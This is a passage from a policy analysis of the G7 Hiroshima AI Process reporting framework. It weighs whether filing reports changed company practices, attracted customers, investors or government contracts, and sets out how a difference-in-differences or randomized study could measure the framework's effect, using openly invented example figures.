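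The best test of these claims is whether anyone can name a practice that changed, and SoftBank comes closest to doing so. In the handbook by Ema and colleagues, SoftBank credits its participation with better AI ethics education and "refined operational rules for generative AI", but it does not say which rules it changed or what they were before. It had also joined the framework's partner network before it filed, so the improvement may have come from that wider involvement.

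The handbook's other company statements describe changes in communication. Microsoft says it now has processes it can reuse for future transparency reports, and Preferred Networks says its sales teams have clearer material for explaining its governance to clients. These changes are useful, but they don't make a model safer. No reporting organization has publicly described adding a specific test or safeguard because a question revealed that it was missing. Some may have done so without disclosing it, since that would mean admitting the earlier gap.

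### Learning from other filers

Companies can read one another's reports and adopt what works. The OECD says filing helps them compare themselves with their peers, and some of the people Ema and colleagues interviewed had clearly read other reports, because they commented on how much the level of detail varied. These comments don't show that any company copied a safeguard.

A company can copy the wording of another company's report much more easily than its practices. The handbook comes with a worksheet that gives two sample answers to each question, one of which could apply to many companies. Ema and colleagues based the samples on reports from April 2025 and tell filers to adapt them to their own situation. The samples help small firms that don't know how much to write. But if later reports resemble earlier ones, readers will not know whether more companies have adopted good practices or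 have only copied the descriptions.

### Customers and investors

Two companies report some outside interest. Preferred Networks says that filing helped it earn the trust of clients who care about risk management. NTT says it has had more requests for advice from global companies and more enquiries from institutional investors in Japan and abroad. It linked the increase to presentations and other efforts to publicize its work, so the report itself may have had little to do with it. Neither company named a client or gave figures.

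The handbook goes further and calls transparency a key factor that directly influences investment decisions, but it gives no example. One person the researchers interviewed said only that investors could become a strong driving force if they came to recognize and value the framework. That suggests they had not yet done so in spring 2025.

SoftBank, Preferred Networks and ABEJA all spoke well of filing a report, but none had filed again by the end of November 2026. They may be late, but they would probably have updated their reports sooner if the reports were bringing in customers or investors.

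### Rewards from governments

Governments are the buyers best placed to reward organizations that report. Bogen and colleagues recommend that Friends Group governments and large companies that deploy AI consider counting a meaningful report in a supplier's favor when they award contracts, partnerships or funding. No public record shows that any government or large buyer has done so.

Japan would be the most likely country to favor reporting companies first, because it started the process and supplied more of the first filers than any other country. The Digital Agency's *行政の進化と革新のための生成AIの調達・利活用に係るガイドライン* (2026) sets rules for how Japanese ministries buy and use generative AI. It cites the Hiroshima Code as part of the international background, which is different from favoring companies that report on it.

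Under the same guideline, ministries buying cloud services that will handle confidential information must in principle choose from lists such as the one kept by ISMAP, a government security assessment program. This gives cloud companies that want the business a strong reason to go through the assessment. A Hiroshima report would be a poor basis for such a rule at present, because the OECD does not check the answers. A ministry could more sensibly ask bidders for a report and then question them about it.

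Other government plans offer filers less. The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group's action plan for 2026 lists workshops, seminars and studies of how the Code fits with other rules, but no preference for filers in public contracts (Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, 2026). Thailand's foreign ministry is to help run workshops that may cover the reporting framework, although version 1 was closed to Thai organizations. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 gives businesses some responsibility for transparency. Filing a report does not count as compliance with the Act, but Ema suggested that filing could help companies prepare for it.

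Encouragement seems to work better than any of these incentives. Japan supplied the most filers in 2025, and France supplied most of the newcomers in 2026, the year of its G7 presidency. Companies in other countries could have expected much the same benefits from customers and investors, but far fewer filed. But the presidency alone is not enough, since Italy held it in 2024 and has had no filers.

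### How weak the pull is

Customers can reward a company for reporting only if they know about the report. In the survey by Bogen and colleagues, about half the respondents knew of the framework but did not know it in detail. The researchers surveyed the AI community, so ordinary business customers probably know even less about it. Companies that deploy other developers' models often did not know of the framework or did not think it was meant for them.

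Bogen and colleagues also point out that fewer than half of the 17 members of the task force that helped shape the questionnaire had filed. The members knew the form especially well, which makes the low rate seem worse, but three of them are not companies and had less reason to report. Of the 14 companies, eight had filed in 2025, counting Google DeepMind as covered by Google's report. The six that had not were Databricks, iGenius, Leonardo, Meta, Mistral AI and OpenText.

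Even the corrected figure is low for companies that spent time designing the form. Meta and Mistral evidently judged that the benefits of reporting did not justify the effort or the exposure, or that they could get the benefits without reporting. A company that helped write the questions has already gained influence and visibility with the G7, two of the motives from the interviews.

### Who chooses to file

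Organizations that file reports were probably better prepared from the start than those that do not. The handbook divides the development of AI governance into seven phases and assumes that an organization has reached phase 4 or 5 before it prepares a report. Fujitsu adopted its company-wide AI commitment in 2019, and Microsoft based its report largely on policies it already had.

Companies with something to show have more reason to report, which creates a selection problem. Suppose that 40 of 100 companies have a program against insider threats, and that 20 of those 40 file a report but only five of the other 60 do. Of the 25 filers, 20 have a program (80%), compared with 20 of the 75 companies that did not file (about 27%). Filers are three times as likely to have a program, even though filing did not lead any company to adopt one.

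The bias could also run the other way, since a company with a poor reputation may file to improve it. Bogen and colleagues also suggest that less mature organizations may use the process to strengthen their risk management. Overall, though, a company with little to report has less reason to volunteer, so good practice among companies that file does not show that filing caused it.

A filer that tightened its AI controls in 2026 may have been preparing for new laws rather than responding to the reporting framework. Hersey pointed to the influence of EU legislation on how filers govern AI, and California's SB 53 took effect between the two rounds of reports.

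### A comparison that could show an effect

A better test would follow filers and similar non-filers over time and compare how much each group changed. It could work like this:

1. Pick practices that outsiders can check without the reports, such as publishing a system card with every major model or offering a public channel for reporting vulnerabilities.
2. Use archived websites to record which companies had each practice in January 2024, before the G7 asked for a monitoring tool. A later starting date could miss changes that companies made while they were helping to design or test the form.
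3. Record the same practices again after each round of reports.
4. Subtract the change among non-filers from the change among filers.

Here are some invented results for the share of companies with a vulnerability channel:

| Group | January 2024 | End of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filers | 60% | 80% | 20 points |
| Similar non-filers | 30% | 45% | 15 points |

The estimated effect of filing is only five points, because 30 points of the 35-point gap at the end of 2026 existed before the framework did.

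The estimate assumes that without the framework both groups would have changed by the same amount. That is more believable if the companies are of the same kind and face the same laws. Meta, xAI and Mistral could serve as a comparison for the developers that filed. Companies that first filed in 2026, such as the model developer Cohere, can also be compared with the 2025 filers during the year before they joined. Since both groups chose to file, they may have similar attitudes to disclosure.

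The reports would be a poor source for this comparison because the questions changed in 2026, and so did what companies had a reason to mention. Also, according to Ema and colleagues, when an organization updated its report in 2025, the earlier version was no longer available on the OECD's site. NTT updated its report in September of that year.

There are too few leading developers for reliable statistics, because a single company's decision could shift the result by several percentage points. Tracing these companies' individual decisions would be more informative. Bogen and colleagues suggest encouraging companies to explain how their governance has changed, whether because of the framework or for other reasons. If an internal memo written while a company was drafting its report proposed a new safeguard in response to one of the framework's questions, it would be much stronger evidence of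 the framework's influence than a general statement about better coordination.

The organizers could run a randomized experiment with small firms. If a workshop on reporting had more applicants than places, they could draw lots to decide which firms attended and invite the rest a year later. The two groups would start out alike on average, so it would be hard to attribute a difference in their practices after a year to which firms had chosen to take part. Some of the invited firms would not file a report, and the workshop might improve their practices anyway. The experiment would thus measure the combined effect of the workshop and the report, which is what a government would want to know when deciding whether to pay for more workshops.
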